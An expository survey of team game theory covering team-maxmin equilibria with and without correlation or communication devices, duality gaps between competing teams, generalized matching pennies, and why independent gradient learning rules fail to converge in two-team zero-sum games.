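In the three-pennies game, nobody learns anything during play, so the only useful thing teammates can share is a coin flip. In bridge or poker, teammates see different cards and moves as the game goes on. Celli and Gatti studied games of this kind in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2018). Game theorists draw these games as trees, in which each branching point is a move and each end point, or leaf, has a payoff.

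Celli and Gatti distinguish teams by when the members can communicate. A team that cannot coordinate its random choices plays a team-maxmin equilibrium (TME). If the members can communicate only before play, a correlation device draws a joint plan and tells each member their part, which gives a team-maxmin equilibrium with a correlation device (TMECor). If they can also communicate during play, they report what they see to a mediator, who recommends their next actions, which gives a team-maxmin equilibrium with a communication device (TMECom).

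They illustrate the differences by adding a spy to the two teammates in the three-pennies game. The spy is a teammate who sees the adversary's move but has no choices to make.

| | No coordination (TME) | Before play (TMECor) | Before and during play (TMECom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pennies | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three pennies with a spy | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Finding the solution in tree games | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial time |

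The spy helps only if the team can talk during play, because the spy can then tell the others which side to show. Communication also makes a TMECom easy to compute, because teammates who pool everything they see act as one player with a perfect memory, and a linear program can solve such a game.

Celli and Gatti measure the losses as ratios between the three values. In a tree with L leaves, the worst-case ratio of TMECom to TME is at least L/2, that of TMECor to TME is at least L/4, and that of TMECom to TMECor is at least √L. All three ratios grow without limit as L increases.

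In random games, the average loss was again much smaller than the worst case. For three-player games with 2,048 leaves, the worst-case ratio of TMECom to TMECor exceeds 45, but Celli and Gatti measured an average below 2. Within an hour, their algorithms could find a TMECom in games with more than 16,000 leaves and a TMECor in games with more than 2,000. The time needed to compute a TME grew quickly with game size and varied enormously from game to game.

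### Why sealed envelopes restore the minimax theorem

Suppose that just before play the teammates secretly draw one of Farina's sealed envelopes, each of which holds a joint plan. Let μ(e) be the probability that they draw envelope e, and let q(t) be the probability that the adversary plays t. Each envelope fixes what every member does, so its payoff against t is a single number, U(e, t). The team's expected payoff is the sum of μ(e) q(t) U(e, t) over all envelopes e and adversary actions t.

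This sum is bilinear (linear in μ when q is fixed, and linear in q when μ is fixed), so von Neumann's theorem applies and we can find the solution with a linear program.

In the three-pennies game there are four envelopes. Only "both heads" and "both tails" can ever win, so against an adversary who shows heads with probability z, the team's payoff is

μ(HH) z + μ(TT)(1 − z).

The team's best guarantee is 1/2, reached by drawing each of these envelopes half the time. The adversary can hold the team to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, so the duality gap of 1/4 has closed.

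*Ex ante coordination in team games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2018) proved that this holds in general. Unless a player can forget having already moved, the outcomes a team can produce by mixing jointly are exactly the weighted averages of those it can produce by mixing independently.

### Games with hidden information

In games with hidden information, a shared coin can also help teammates hide a message from the adversary. Carminati and colleagues describe a game in which the first teammate sees a random bit and then publicly announces a bit. The second teammate and the adversary each guess the original bit, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the adversary is wrong. Without a shared coin, the adversary learns as much from the announcement as the second teammate does. The team wins a quarter of the time, which gives a value of −1/2 if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

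If the teammates share a secret coin flip, they can use it as an encryption key. The first teammate announces the true bit on heads and the opposite bit on tails, so the second can recover the true bit, while the adversary hears a bit that is equally likely to be true or false. The team now wins half the time, and the value rises to 0.

A joint plan specifies what each member does in every situation that member might face, so the number of joint plans grows exponentially with the number of situations. The linear program for finding a TMECor then becomes too large to write down, which is why the problem is NP-hard in tree games, although it is easy when the joint actions fit in a table. However, Celli and Gatti proved that there is always a TMECor in which the team randomizes over no more joint plans than the adversary has sequences of moves.

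Their algorithm searches for those few envelopes. It begins with one, solves the small game that results, and finds the joint plan that does best against the adversary's current strategy. It adds that plan as a new envelope and repeats until the best plan is already in the collection. Finding the best joint plan is the slow step, because it is hard even to approximate, although the adversary's strategy is known.

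Farina, Celli and colleagues replaced this procedure with fictitious team-play. It adapts fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each side repeatedly best-responds to the average of the other side's past play. They first convert the team game into an equivalent two-player game between the adversary and a single team player. The conversion is difficult because a player who moves for both teammates has to know the first member's cards at one moment and forget them at the next. In their converted game, the team player never has to forget anything, and the game is smaller than a table of all plans. Fictitious team-play converges to an optimal coordinated strategy and has a usable strategy whenever it is stopped. In their experiments, it was much faster than the algorithm of Celli and Gatti.

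Carminati and colleagues remove the forgetting in another way. Their coordinator never sees anybody's private cards. It tracks a belief, which is the set of positions consistent with what all the teammates know in common, and tells the member about to move what to do with every hand they might hold, such as "bet with a king, otherwise pass". The result is an ordinary two-player game. Many lines of play lead to the same belief, so merging the repeated beliefs into single nodes turns the tree into a more compact network called the team belief DAG (directed acyclic graph).

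The size of this network is at most on the order of |H|(b + 1)^(k+1), where |H| is the number of positions in the original game, b is the largest number of actions at any decision, and k measures how much the teammates' private information differs. With b = 2, the multiplier (b + 1)^(k+1) is 81 for k = 3 and 177,147 for k = 10. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can remove the dependence on b from the multiplier.

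Once the network exists, a standard method called counterfactual regret minimisation can solve the game by running a separate no-regret learner at each decision. Carminati and colleagues found this much faster than earlier methods on a range of standard team games when k is small.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Generic Multi-Player Transformation Algorithm*, use a coordinator who acts for one member at a time and chooses an action for each hand that member might hold. On four small variants of Kuhn and Leduc poker, simplified card games often used for testing, they report finding a TMECor 168 to 694 times faster than the previous best method. They also solved a five-player game that earlier algorithms could not handle. Their statement that the growth in actions and nodes falls "from exponential to constant level" needs qualifying because finding a TMECor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP,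 no fast conversion can turn every team game into an equivalent two-player game of modest size. The speed-ups are good evidence about small poker games but do not make the worst case easier.

### Trying again without a shared signal

A team may get more than one attempt. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the three-pennies game. Two robots push an object left or right while an adversary opens a door on one side. If both push towards the open side, they win. If both push towards the closed side, they try again. If they push in opposite directions, the object breaks.

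Robots that share a secret coin never break the object, so they eventually win with probability 1. If they toss separate fair coins, in each round they succeed with probability 1/4, break the object with probability 1/2, and otherwise try again. They therefore win with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, and no independent strategies can guarantee more. Deciding whether a team can win with probability 1 in games like this is NP-complete when its members randomize independently, even with three players, but takes polynomial time when they share a signal.

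In *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (October 2026), Brice, Henzinger and colleagues study teams that can bring their probability of winning as close to 1 as they like without reaching 1. In their example, two robots must slip through a guarded door. In each round, each robot crosses or hides, and the adversary scans one of them. The team wins if a robot crosses alone and unscanned. A robot that crosses alone and is scanned must try again, and if both cross together, they break.

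Suppose each robot crosses with a small probability ε in every round. In each round, a win has probability ε(1 − ε) and a breakage has probability ε², so the robots eventually win with probability 1 − ε. Without a signal, the game takes longer, lasting 1/ε rounds on average, or about 100 rounds for a 99% chance of winning.

Brice, Henzinger and colleagues prove that deciding whether a team can get arbitrarily close to certainty of reaching a goal is NP-complete. The harder half of the proof is membership in NP, which holds because only the relative speeds at which the action probabilities shrink matter, and a short certificate can record them. If the team must instead avoid bad states forever, it can get arbitrarily close to certainty only when it can achieve certainty, and deciding whether it can takes polynomial time.

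### What a shared signal requires

Teammates who use a common clock as their signal must keep secret the rule that matches times to envelopes, because the adversary can usually read the clock too. They must also stay synchronized. If one of the two teammates in the three-pennies game reads the wrong entry in their shared list of coin tosses, their coins become independent and the team's chance of winning falls back to a quarter.

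Some teams cannot meet these conditions. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues mention sensors that lose contact with one another when a network fails, and components that one developer programmed together and then shipped separately. Celli and Gatti mention security agencies that may not share information, and units that must operate in stealth.

*Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) shows that a signal the adversary also sees does not help the team. The adversary can reply to whatever the teammates do at each value of the signal, so they could do at least as well by always playing as if it showed the value that is best for them. In the three-pennies game this leaves them with 1/4.

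A shared random signal can help a team even if only some members see it. In *Dicey Games*, three teammates and an adversary each choose heads or tails, and the team wins if all four choices match. The team can guarantee a winning probability of 1/8 if its members randomize independently, 1/4 if two of them share a signal, and 1/2 if all three do. Another possibility is that each pair shares its own random number between 0 and 1, so every member sees two numbers. The best strategy is then for each member to choose heads if both numbers are at least some threshold α, and tails otherwise.

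All three show heads if all three numbers are at least α, which has probability (1 − α)³. All three show tails if at least two numbers fall below α, which has probability 3α² − 2α³. These probabilities are equal at α ≈ 0.347, where the team wins with probability about 0.278 whichever side the adversary shows.

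## Two teams of several players: which equilibria exist (2017–2022)

A single adversary can carry out any reply to the team's plan alone. If the adversary is instead a second team, its most damaging reply may require several members to act together, and they too may have no way to coordinate. Whether an equilibrium exists then depends on which deviations it has to withstand and on how the teams randomize their play.

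Call the teams A and B, and let u be A's payoff, so that B receives −u.

### Nash equilibrium, team-Nash equilibrium and saddle points

A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone, and Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game between teams has one.

*Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2024) defines a team-Nash equilibrium (TNE) over joint strategies, which are probability distributions over a team's combinations of actions. At a TNE, no team can gain by switching to a different joint strategy while the other teams keep theirs. The paper measures how far a profile is from a TNE by adding up what each team could gain from such a switch, and calls the sum the team-Nash gap.

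A TNE always exists. If we treat each team as one player whose actions are its members' combinations of actions, the game is finite and Nash's theorem applies. With two teams and opposite payoffs, von Neumann's theorem applies too, so all TNEs have the same value. Against a single adversary, a TNE is the same as a TMECor, and its value in the three-pennies game is 1/2.

For games with infinitely many actions and private information, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022) prove in *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* that an equilibrium between teams exists if the members of each team share a source of randomness, the action sets are compact, and the payoff is bounded and continuous in the actions. They also assume a condition on what teammates observe, which fails, for example, if two teammates see exactly the same continuously distributed number. Shared randomness matters because it makes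 each team's set of plans convex.

A saddle point in independent strategies is a pair of independent team profiles (x\*, y\*) such that, for all independent profiles x and y,

u(x, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y).

Here a whole team may deviate, but only to another independent profile. Every saddle point is therefore a Nash equilibrium. However, a game has a saddle point only if A's maxmin and minmax values over independent profiles are equal.

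To see why, suppose (x\*, y\*) is a saddle point. If B commits to y\*, A can get at most u(x\*, y\*), so the minmax value is at most u(x\*, y\*). If A commits to x\*, B cannot push A below u(x\*, y\*), so the maxmin value is at least u(x\*, y\*). Since the maxmin value never exceeds the minmax value, the two are equal.

Conversely, suppose both values equal v. Let x\* be a profile that guarantees A at least v, and let y\* be a profile that holds A to at most v. Then u(x\*, y\*) = v, and neither team can do better by switching to another independent profile. So (x\*, y\*) is a saddle point.

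### Generalized matching pennies

Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2023), in *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, devised generalized matching pennies (GMP) as a test for learning algorithms. It also shows how the equilibrium notions come apart. Each team has two members, and each member shows heads or tails. A team agrees if its members show the same side. If both teams agree, they play ordinary matching pennies, with A as the Matcher. If only one team agrees, the other pays it a penalty ω between 0 and 1. If neither agrees, nobody pays. A's payoffs are:

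| | B: both heads | B: one of each | B: both tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: both heads** | 1 | ω | −1 |
| **A: one of each** | −ω | 0 | −ω |
| **A: both tails** | −1 | ω | 1 |

Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that A's members show heads, and let y₁ and y₂ be the corresponding probabilities for B's members. The algebra is simpler with aᵢ = 2xᵢ − 1 and bⱼ = 2yⱼ − 1, which run from −1 (always tails) through 0 (a fair coin) to 1 (always heads).

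A's chance of showing two heads minus its chance of showing two tails is (a₁ + a₂)/2, and its chance of agreeing is (1 + a₁a₂)/2. The matching-pennies part of the payoff is the product of the two teams' heads-minus-tails differences. The penalties add ω times A's chance of agreeing minus B's. So

u = (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂)/4 + (ω/2)(a₁a₂ − b₁b₂).

**Maxmin value.** If A commits first, B's best reply is for both members to show the side that A is less likely to show. This leaves A with

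(ω/2)a₁a₂ − |a₁ + a₂|/2 − ω/2.

A's maxmin value is −ω/2, which A can guarantee only with fair coins. If a₁ + a₂ = 0 but the coins are not fair, a₁a₂ is negative, so A gets less. Otherwise, the first term adds at most ω|a₁ + a₂|/4, which is less than the |a₁ + a₂|/2 that A loses through the second term.

**Minmax value.** The game is the same for B as for A if B's members swap the names of their sides. B can therefore also guarantee itself −ω/2, and A's minmax value is ω/2. The maxmin and minmax values differ by ω, so the game has no saddle point in independent strategies.

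**Nash equilibrium.** If everyone tosses a fair coin, the payoff is 0, and no single player can change it. Kalogiannis and colleagues state that this is the only Nash equilibrium, which we can check in a few steps:

- The more often one teammate shows heads, the more the other gains from heads. If a₁ were larger than a₂, the second member would have a stronger reason than the first to show heads but would show them less often, which cannot happen in equilibrium. So teammates play alike, and we can write a for both of A's members and b for both of B's.
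- A's members want to move towards heads when b + ωa > 0, and B's members when ωb − a > 0.
- Suppose a > 0. For A's members not to prefer tails, b must be at least −ωa, which is above −1. B's members therefore sometimes show heads, which requires ωb ≥ a, so b is positive too. But then A's members always show heads, so a = 1 and b ≥ 1/ω > 1, which is impossible.
- The same argument rules out a < 0. If a = 0, then b = 0, because A's members would otherwise move to one side.

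The Nash equilibrium gives A 0, more than its maxmin value of −ω/2. No Nash equilibrium against a single adversary gives a team more than its team-maxmin value, because the adversary's best response is the opposing side's most damaging reply. In GMP, the most damaging reply to A's fair coins is for both of B's members to show the same side, and neither can do this by switching alone.

A TNE also gives a payoff of 0 in GMP, but the members of each team copy a coin they share, so they always agree. When all four players toss separate coins, either team could gain ω/2 by switching jointly to heads, so the team-Nash gap is ω.

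Kalogiannis and colleagues note that at ω = 1 the game also has four pure Nash equilibria, one for each way in which the members of each team can agree among themselves. If everybody shows heads, for example, B loses 1. A member of B who switches to tails gains nothing, because B then loses 1 as a penalty for disagreeing. A's payoff in these equilibria is either 1 or −1, so Nash payoffs can lie outside the range between A's maxmin value of −1/2 and its minmax value of 1/2.

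### Why the 1997 proof breaks

The proof for a single adversary takes a team-maxmin profile, adds up the payoffs from deviations by one member at a time, and applies the minimax theorem to the sum. In GMP, A's team-maxmin profile is two fair coins, and the sum is

S = (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂)/4 − ωb₁b₂.

S is linear in A's choices, as before. It would also be linear in B's choices if B were a single adversary, but the product b₁b₂ makes it non-convex in them. A can guarantee −ω in S by tossing fair coins. If B commits first, A's best reply earns |b₁ + b₂|/2 − ωb₁b₂, which is never below 0. The minimax theorem therefore fails for S, and the proof yields no strategy for B.

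B's most damaging replies to A's two fair coins are "both heads" and "both tails". Against the first, each of A's members would gain by switching to heads, and against the second, by switching to tails. An even mixture of the two replies would leave A's members with nothing to gain by switching, but B's members cannot produce it without a shared coin, because separate fair coins disagree half the time.

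If B's members can mix jointly while A's cannot, B counts as one player, so the 1997 theorem applies again. A's members toss two fair coins, B's members follow one shared coin, and A gets −ω/2. No member of A can improve this payoff by deviating alone.

Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem as one of optimisation. In a two-team game, one team tries to minimise a function that the other tries to maximise, and the function stops being convex or concave in a team's strategy once that team has several members. When a team faces a single adversary, this happens only in the team's strategy.

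### How much is it worth to commit second?

Schulman and Vazirani (2017) were the first to work out how large the duality gap between two teams can be, and published the full proofs in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (2019). Their interest came partly from economics, where firms find it hard to coordinate their staff, and partly from biology. In one model of evolution, a species is a team, its genes are the players, and the variants of each gene are the actions. The frequencies of the variants are independent across genes, so the team's players mix independently.

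Suppose each team has k members with m actions each, and all payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The gap can then never exceed 2. For m = 2, the largest possible gap is exactly

2(1 − 2^(1−k)).

For m > 2, it is at most 2(1 − m^(1−k)) and at least 2(1 − m^(−(1−o(1))k)), where o(1) shrinks to 0 as the teams grow.

| Members per team, two actions each | Largest duality gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
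| 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 1.996 |

GMP has two members per team and two actions per member. The maximum gap for games of this size is 1, and GMP's gap, ω, approaches it as ω approaches 1. At ω = 1, GMP is the game that Schulman and Vazirani use for teams of two.

For larger teams, the rule is the same, except that a team agrees only if all k members show the same side. A team that agrees wins 1 from a team that does not. Suppose A commits first and its members show heads with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ. B can reply with all heads, which loses only if A shows all heads, or with all tails, which loses only if A shows all tails. The product of these two probabilities is at most 4^(−k), so one of them is at most 2^(−k). B therefore earns at least 1 − 2^(1−k) by choosing the corresponding reply. A can do the same if B commits first, so the gap is at least 2 − 2^(2−k).

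Schulman and Vazirani prove the upper limit, that no game is worse, by turning a joint plan into an independent one. The team can do much worse if each member simply keeps playing each action as often as in the joint plan. Suppose a team scores only when both members show tails, and the joint plan makes both do so 1% of the time. If each member independently shows tails 1% of the time, both do so only 0.01% of the time.

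The solution is to make rare actions more common. A member who plays an action with probability p in the joint plan now plays it with probability at least m^(1/k − 1) × p^(1/k). A member's minimum probabilities never add up to more than 1, so the member can meet all of them. In the example, each member shows tails about 7.1% of the time, and both do so 0.5% of the time, half as often as in the joint plan.

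In general, every combination of actions comes up at least m^(1−k) times as often as before. The new plan therefore does as well as the old one for a fraction m^(1−k) of the time, and at worst earns −1 otherwise. If V is A's value when both teams mix jointly, A loses at most

(1 + V)(1 − m^(1−k))

by mixing independently. Schulman and Vazirani call this loss the team's defensive gap. B's defensive gap is at most (1 − V)(1 − m^(1−k)), and the duality gap is the sum of the two, so V cancels.

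A team that commits second does not need to randomize, because one of its best replies is always a single combination of actions. A's defensive gap is therefore the same whether or not B can mix jointly. The gap is what A loses when B can mix jointly and A cannot. If V = 0 and each player has two actions, it can be as large as 1 − 2^(1−k).

Both teams in GMP have a defensive gap of ω/2. If the team's payoff for a loss in the three-pennies game is −1 instead of 0, the team has a defensive gap of 1/2 and the adversary has none. This is the largest possible gap for a team of two with two actions each when V = 0.

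**More than two actions.** For m > 2, Schulman and Vazirani prove that bad games exist without constructing one explicitly. They draw a fixed number of random passwords, each assigning an action to every one of a team's k members. A team that plays a password beats one that does not. If both teams play passwords, a fixed list decides which password wins, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Members who mix independently can give only a few passwords a probability much above m^(−k). Paul Erdős proved in 1963 that there are lists in which, for every small set of passwords, some other password beats every password in the set. The team that commits second plays a password that beats those few.

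**The order of individual players.** Players from opposing teams could also take turns to commit, with later players seeing the probabilities that earlier ones chose. In the coin game, a team is at a serious disadvantage if two of its members must go first, however many members follow. Either the chance that both show heads or the chance that both show tails is at most 1/4. The other team can show that side and win with probability at least 3/4, for an average payoff of at least 1/2.

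Schulman and Vazirani construct another game in which order matters less abruptly, because the payoff changes gradually with the number of players on each side who choose a particular one of their two actions. Its duality gap is at least 2/9 for teams of two or more players. But with k players per team, swapping two neighbours in the order changes the value by less than 7/(9k), which is under 0.008 for teams of 100.

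### One name for several equilibria

Papers on team games use similar names for different things. Anagnostides and colleagues (2023) define team-maxmin and team-minmax equilibria for two teams, depending on which side commits first. The committing team plays its best independent profile, and the other team plays a best reply. Such a pair always exists but may not be a Nash equilibrium. In GMP, for example, suppose A's members each flip a fair coin and B's members both show heads. This pair meets the definition, but each of A's members would gain by showing heads.

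TNE assumes joint mixing, so it is better understood as a generalisation of TMECor. Donmez and colleagues instead describe it as a generalisation of the "team-minimax equilibrium" and cite von Stengel and Koller's 1997 paper, whose solution assumes independent mixing.

The name "Team Nash Equilibrium" is also misleading, because Kartik and colleagues use it for a saddle point in independent strategies, which GMP does not have.

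| Term | Used by | Meaning | Always exists? | A's payoff in GMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-maxmin equilibrium | von Stengel and Koller | Nash equilibrium in which an independently mixing team has its best guarantee against one adversary | Yes | −ω/2 if B mixes jointly |
| Team-maxmin equilibrium for two teams | Anagnostides and colleagues | The maximising team commits to its best independent profile and the other team replies | Yes, but it may not be a Nash equilibrium | −ω/2 |
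| Team-minmax equilibrium for two teams | Anagnostides and colleagues | The minimising team commits first | Yes, but it may not be a Nash equilibrium | ω/2 |
| Team-minimax equilibrium | Donmez and colleagues | TNE with two teams | Yes | 0 |
| Team-Nash equilibrium (TNE) | Donmez and colleagues | No team gains by changing its joint strategy | Yes | 0 |
| Team Nash Equilibrium | Kartik and colleagues | Saddle point in independent strategies | Only if the maxmin and minmax values agree | None |

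TNE gives the teams a single value, which makes it the natural benchmark when teammates can share a secret signal. Kalogiannis and colleagues argue for studying ordinary Nash equilibria as well, because the other team may be able to see the signal, or players may not know in advance who shares their interests. Their examples include several uncoordinated defenders facing several uncoordinated attackers. They conclude that no single equilibrium notion suits every game between two teams, which seems right, since the choice depends on what the players can do together.

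### When the teams' payoffs are not opposite

In *Games Played by Teams of Players*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2022) study general-sum games, where one team's gain need not be the other's loss. They consider a different kind of team, whose members share one payoff but choose a single action together, for example by voting, so they cannot fail to coordinate. Members may still disagree, because each one's estimate of an action's value contains a private error.

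A team equilibrium assigns each team a probability for each of its actions. Each member has correct expectations about how the other teams will play and judges each action accordingly. Applying the team's voting rule to these judgments must produce each action with its equilibrium probability. If the private errors have a probability density, the probabilities that the vote produces change continuously with the other teams' play, and a fixed-point argument like Nash's shows that an equilibrium exists.

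Suppose a team chooses between two actions by majority vote, and each member independently favours the better one 60% of the time. A team of three chooses the better action about 65% of the time, and a team of 101 about 98% of the time. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel identify conditions under which team equilibria approach Nash equilibria as teams grow. They also find conditions on the voting rule under which a team is more likely to choose actions with higher equilibrium payoffs.

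They later applied the idea to conflicts in which each side can bluff, in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (2025). Their experiment varied the payoffs, the size of the groups and the voting rule. The groups' behaviour departed from perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the standard prediction for games with hidden information.

Information can also be harmful in general-sum games. In an example from Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, two teams try to get their average guess close to a hidden number between 0 and 1. Each team's loss is a penalty for its own error plus a further penalty if the other team's average is exactly right. If nobody knows anything about the number, both averages are 1/2 and each team's expected loss is 1/6. If everybody sees it, the only equilibrium without randomisation is for both teams to match it exactly, and each team's loss is 2. But they prove that in zero-sum games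 between teams with shared randomness, extra information never hurts the team that receives it.

### Competing teams with private information

Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues study games in which teams play over many rounds, their members learn different things, and players can condition their actions on long histories. They prove that equilibria exist in which players compress only their private information, and that these equilibria produce the same set of payoffs as all Nash equilibria. Equilibria in which players also compress their common information may not exist.

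Kartik and colleagues consider two teams with opposite payoffs whose members randomise independently. The minmax and maxmin values, which they call the upper and lower values, always exist but may differ. To bound these values, they replace each team with a coordinator. This coordinator is like that of Carminati and colleagues, except that it knows only what every player on both teams knows and can tell members to randomise.

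The lower and upper values of this new game lie between those of the original, so they limit what either team can achieve. If the original game has a saddle point, all four values are equal. Kartik and colleagues compute the new values by working backwards from the last round. In each round, they need only the common belief, which is the probability of each possible state of the game and of the players' private knowledge, given the public information.

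The method gives the exact upper value and a strategy that achieves it when the minimising team is the only one whose choices affect the common belief. This happens, for example, when all members of the other team have the same information and the minimising team has it too.

Kartik and colleagues apply this case to a team that protects two sites, one of which is vulnerable. One member knows which site it is and can send signals, but both the teammate who guards a site and the attacker see them. If the attacker strikes both sites, a guard at the vulnerable one limits the damage. The attacker can instead target one site, which does great damage if that site is vulnerable, even with a guard there, but puts the attacker out of action for a while if it is not.

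In the computed strategy, the signals reveal a lot when the two sites seem equally likely to be vulnerable. They reveal almost nothing when the common belief already gives one site a 0.72 probability of being vulnerable, because further hints would help the attacker choose a target.

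## Independent gradient learning between two teams, and why it fails (2021–2023)

Generalized matching pennies (GMP) has exactly one Nash equilibrium when the penalty ω is between 0 and 1, in which all four players toss fair coins. Kalogiannis and colleagues proved for four widely used learning rules that, when each player runs the rule independently and adjusts their strategy in small enough steps, play almost never settles at this equilibrium or anywhere else.

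### Four learning rules

In each round, agent i observes its payoff vector gᵢ, the current expected payoff of each of its actions. It does not need to know anyone's payoff function or who is on its team. Let xᵢ(t) be its mixed strategy in round t. The step size η is a small positive number, and Π replaces a vector with the nearest probability distribution.

- Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) shifts probability towards the actions that currently pay more: xᵢ(t+1) = Π[xᵢ(t) + η gᵢ(t)]. The name reflects that one side climbs the payoff u while the other descends it.
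- Optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA) also uses the previous round's payoffs: xᵢ(t+1) = Π[xᵢ(t) + 2η gᵢ(t) − η gᵢ(t−1)]. This is GDA applied to a forecast, which assumes that payoffs will change in the next round as they did in the last.
- Extra-gradient (EG) takes a trial step, xᵢ(t+½) = Π[xᵢ(t) + η gᵢ(t)]. It then goes back and steps using the payoffs found there: xᵢ(t+1) = Π[xᵢ(t) + η gᵢ(t+½)]. All agents have to take their trial steps together.
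- Optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU) multiplies the probability of each action k by exp(2η gᵢₖ(t) − η gᵢₖ(t−1)), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

With two actions, it is enough to track the probability of heads. From here on, a GDA player raises that probability by η times the payoff advantage of heads over tails. (The projection Π in the formula above halves this move, which only rescales η.)

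### One player on each side

In ordinary matching pennies, let a and b be the Matcher's and Mismatcher's leanings towards heads, on the −1 to 1 scale used for GMP. The Matcher's expected payoff is then ab, and GDA changes a to a + 4ηb and b to b − 4ηa. The Matcher moves towards the side the Mismatcher favours, while the Mismatcher moves away from the side the Matcher favours, so play circles the equilibrium at a = b = 0. Each step also lands slightly outside the circle, and with η = 0.1 the distance from equilibrium grows by 7.7% per round. With suitable step sizes, GDA has low regret, so the players' average strategies still approach equilibrium.

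The other rules correct the overshoot. With the same step size, EG brings play about 7% closer to equilibrium each round, and OGDA about 11%. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) cites a series of proofs that simple independent rules can reach the mixed equilibria of two-player zero-sum games.

These circles arise because the game's continuous-time dynamics are Hamiltonian, like those of a frictionless pendulum, so play never gets closer to the equilibrium. *Implicit Midpoint Gradient Descent* (2026) constructs a step-by-step rule that keeps the orbits bounded and converges to equilibrium in two-player games with unconstrained strategies.

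*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) shows that gradient play in two-player zero-sum games converges to any equilibrium where each player's payoff curves downwards in their own strategy, if it starts close enough. Mixed equilibria of matrix games lack this curvature, which would damp the players' movements, because a player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities.

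### Why play spirals outwards in GMP

Recall that A's payoff in GMP is

u = (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂)/4 + (ω/2)(a₁a₂ − b₁b₂).

Suppose all players continuously follow the slope of their own payoffs. The first member of each team then changes strategy at the rate

a₁′ = (b₁ + b₂)/4 + (ω/2)a₂ and b₁′ = −(a₁ + a₂)/4 + (ω/2)b₂,

and the second members do likewise. Adding the teammates' equations, and writing A = a₁ + a₂ and B = b₁ + b₂, gives

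A′ = (ω/2)A + B/2 and B′ = (ω/2)B − A/2.

The terms B/2 and −A/2 produce the chase from matching pennies, which makes play rotate. The terms with ω make each team's lean grow at a rate proportional to its size. The system's eigenvalues are ω/2 ± i/2, where the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation and the real part gives the rate of growth. Over one turn, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of e^(2πω), which is about 23 when ω = 1/2.

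The difference between teammates, by contrast, decays to zero, since (a₁ − a₂)′ = −(ω/2)(a₁ − a₂). The teammates therefore come to play alike while both move away from the equilibrium.

The effect comes entirely from teammates' incentive to agree. Half the squared distance from equilibrium, (a₁² + a₂² + b₁² + b₂²)/2, changes at the rate ω(a₁a₂ + b₁b₂), because the matching-pennies terms cancel. If one teammate leans towards heads, the other gains by leaning the same way, which gives the first a reason to lean further. The equilibrium requires all four players to be unpredictable, but this incentive makes them predictable. It also puts GMP outside the usual convergence proofs for EG, which assume that the gradient never points away from the equilibrium, or does so only slightly.

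A short simulation of GDA with ω = 1/2 and η = 0.1 shows both effects. Three players start by showing heads 50% of the time, and A's first member starts at 60%.

| Round | A's first member shows heads | A's second member shows heads | Each of B's members shows heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 52% | 43% |
| 10 | 48% | 45% | 35% |
| 15 | 27% | 25% | 39% |
| 20 | 9% | 8% | 70% |

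A's members end up showing heads with probabilities within about a percentage point of each other, while both teams' swings widen by nearly 12% per round. By round 23, B's members always show heads. A's members then swing from tails to heads to match them, B's members switch to tails, and the cycle continues around the edge of the strategy space.

### How general the failure is

Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that GDA fails in a much wider class of games, using a condition called weak stability. An equilibrium is weakly stable if, whenever any player who randomises switches to playing one of their actions with certainty, their teammates remain indifferent between the actions they use. Pure equilibria are weakly stable because no player randomises. The equilibrium of GMP is not, because if one member of A always shows heads, the other earns ω more from heads than from tails. The paper cites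 a result that mixed equilibria are not weakly stable in generic games, which are roughly those without payoff ties.

The theorem applies to an equilibrium that is not weakly stable and in which every player uses every action. GDA with a step size below 1/L reaches this equilibrium only from a set of starting points with measure zero, so a randomly chosen start has probability 0 of leading to it. Here L bounds how quickly the payoff gradients can change.

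The proof uses the fact that one round of GDA multiplies small deviations from the equilibrium by I + ηH, where the matrix H describes how each player's payoff gradient changes with everyone's probabilities. Payoffs are linear in each player's own probabilities, so H has a zero diagonal and its eigenvalues sum to zero. If an eigenvalue has a positive real part, play moves away from the equilibrium. If the eigenvalues are all purely imaginary, and not all zero, play spirals outward, as in matching pennies.

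That leaves the case in which every eigenvalue is zero. The paper's inequality is meant to exclude this case but does not. In a game with u = a₁(a₂ − b), for example, the fair-coin equilibrium is not weakly stable, yet every eigenvalue is zero. The gap concerns only degenerate games in which H has no inverse, so it does not affect GMP. The eigenvalues for GMP are −2ω (twice) and 2ω ± 2i, which is four times the earlier scale because players now adjust probabilities instead of a and b.

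The paper's main negative theorem covers all four rules in GMP for every ω between 0 and 1. If the steps are small enough, the set of starting points from which play converges has measure zero.

| Rule | What an agent uses | One player per side | Step sizes for which failure in GMP is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | Current payoff vector | Averages approach equilibrium, but current play spirals away | η < 1/4 |
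| OGDA | Current and previous payoff vectors | Current play converges | η < 1/8 and η < ω |
| EG | Two payoff vectors per round | Current play converges | η < ω/2 |
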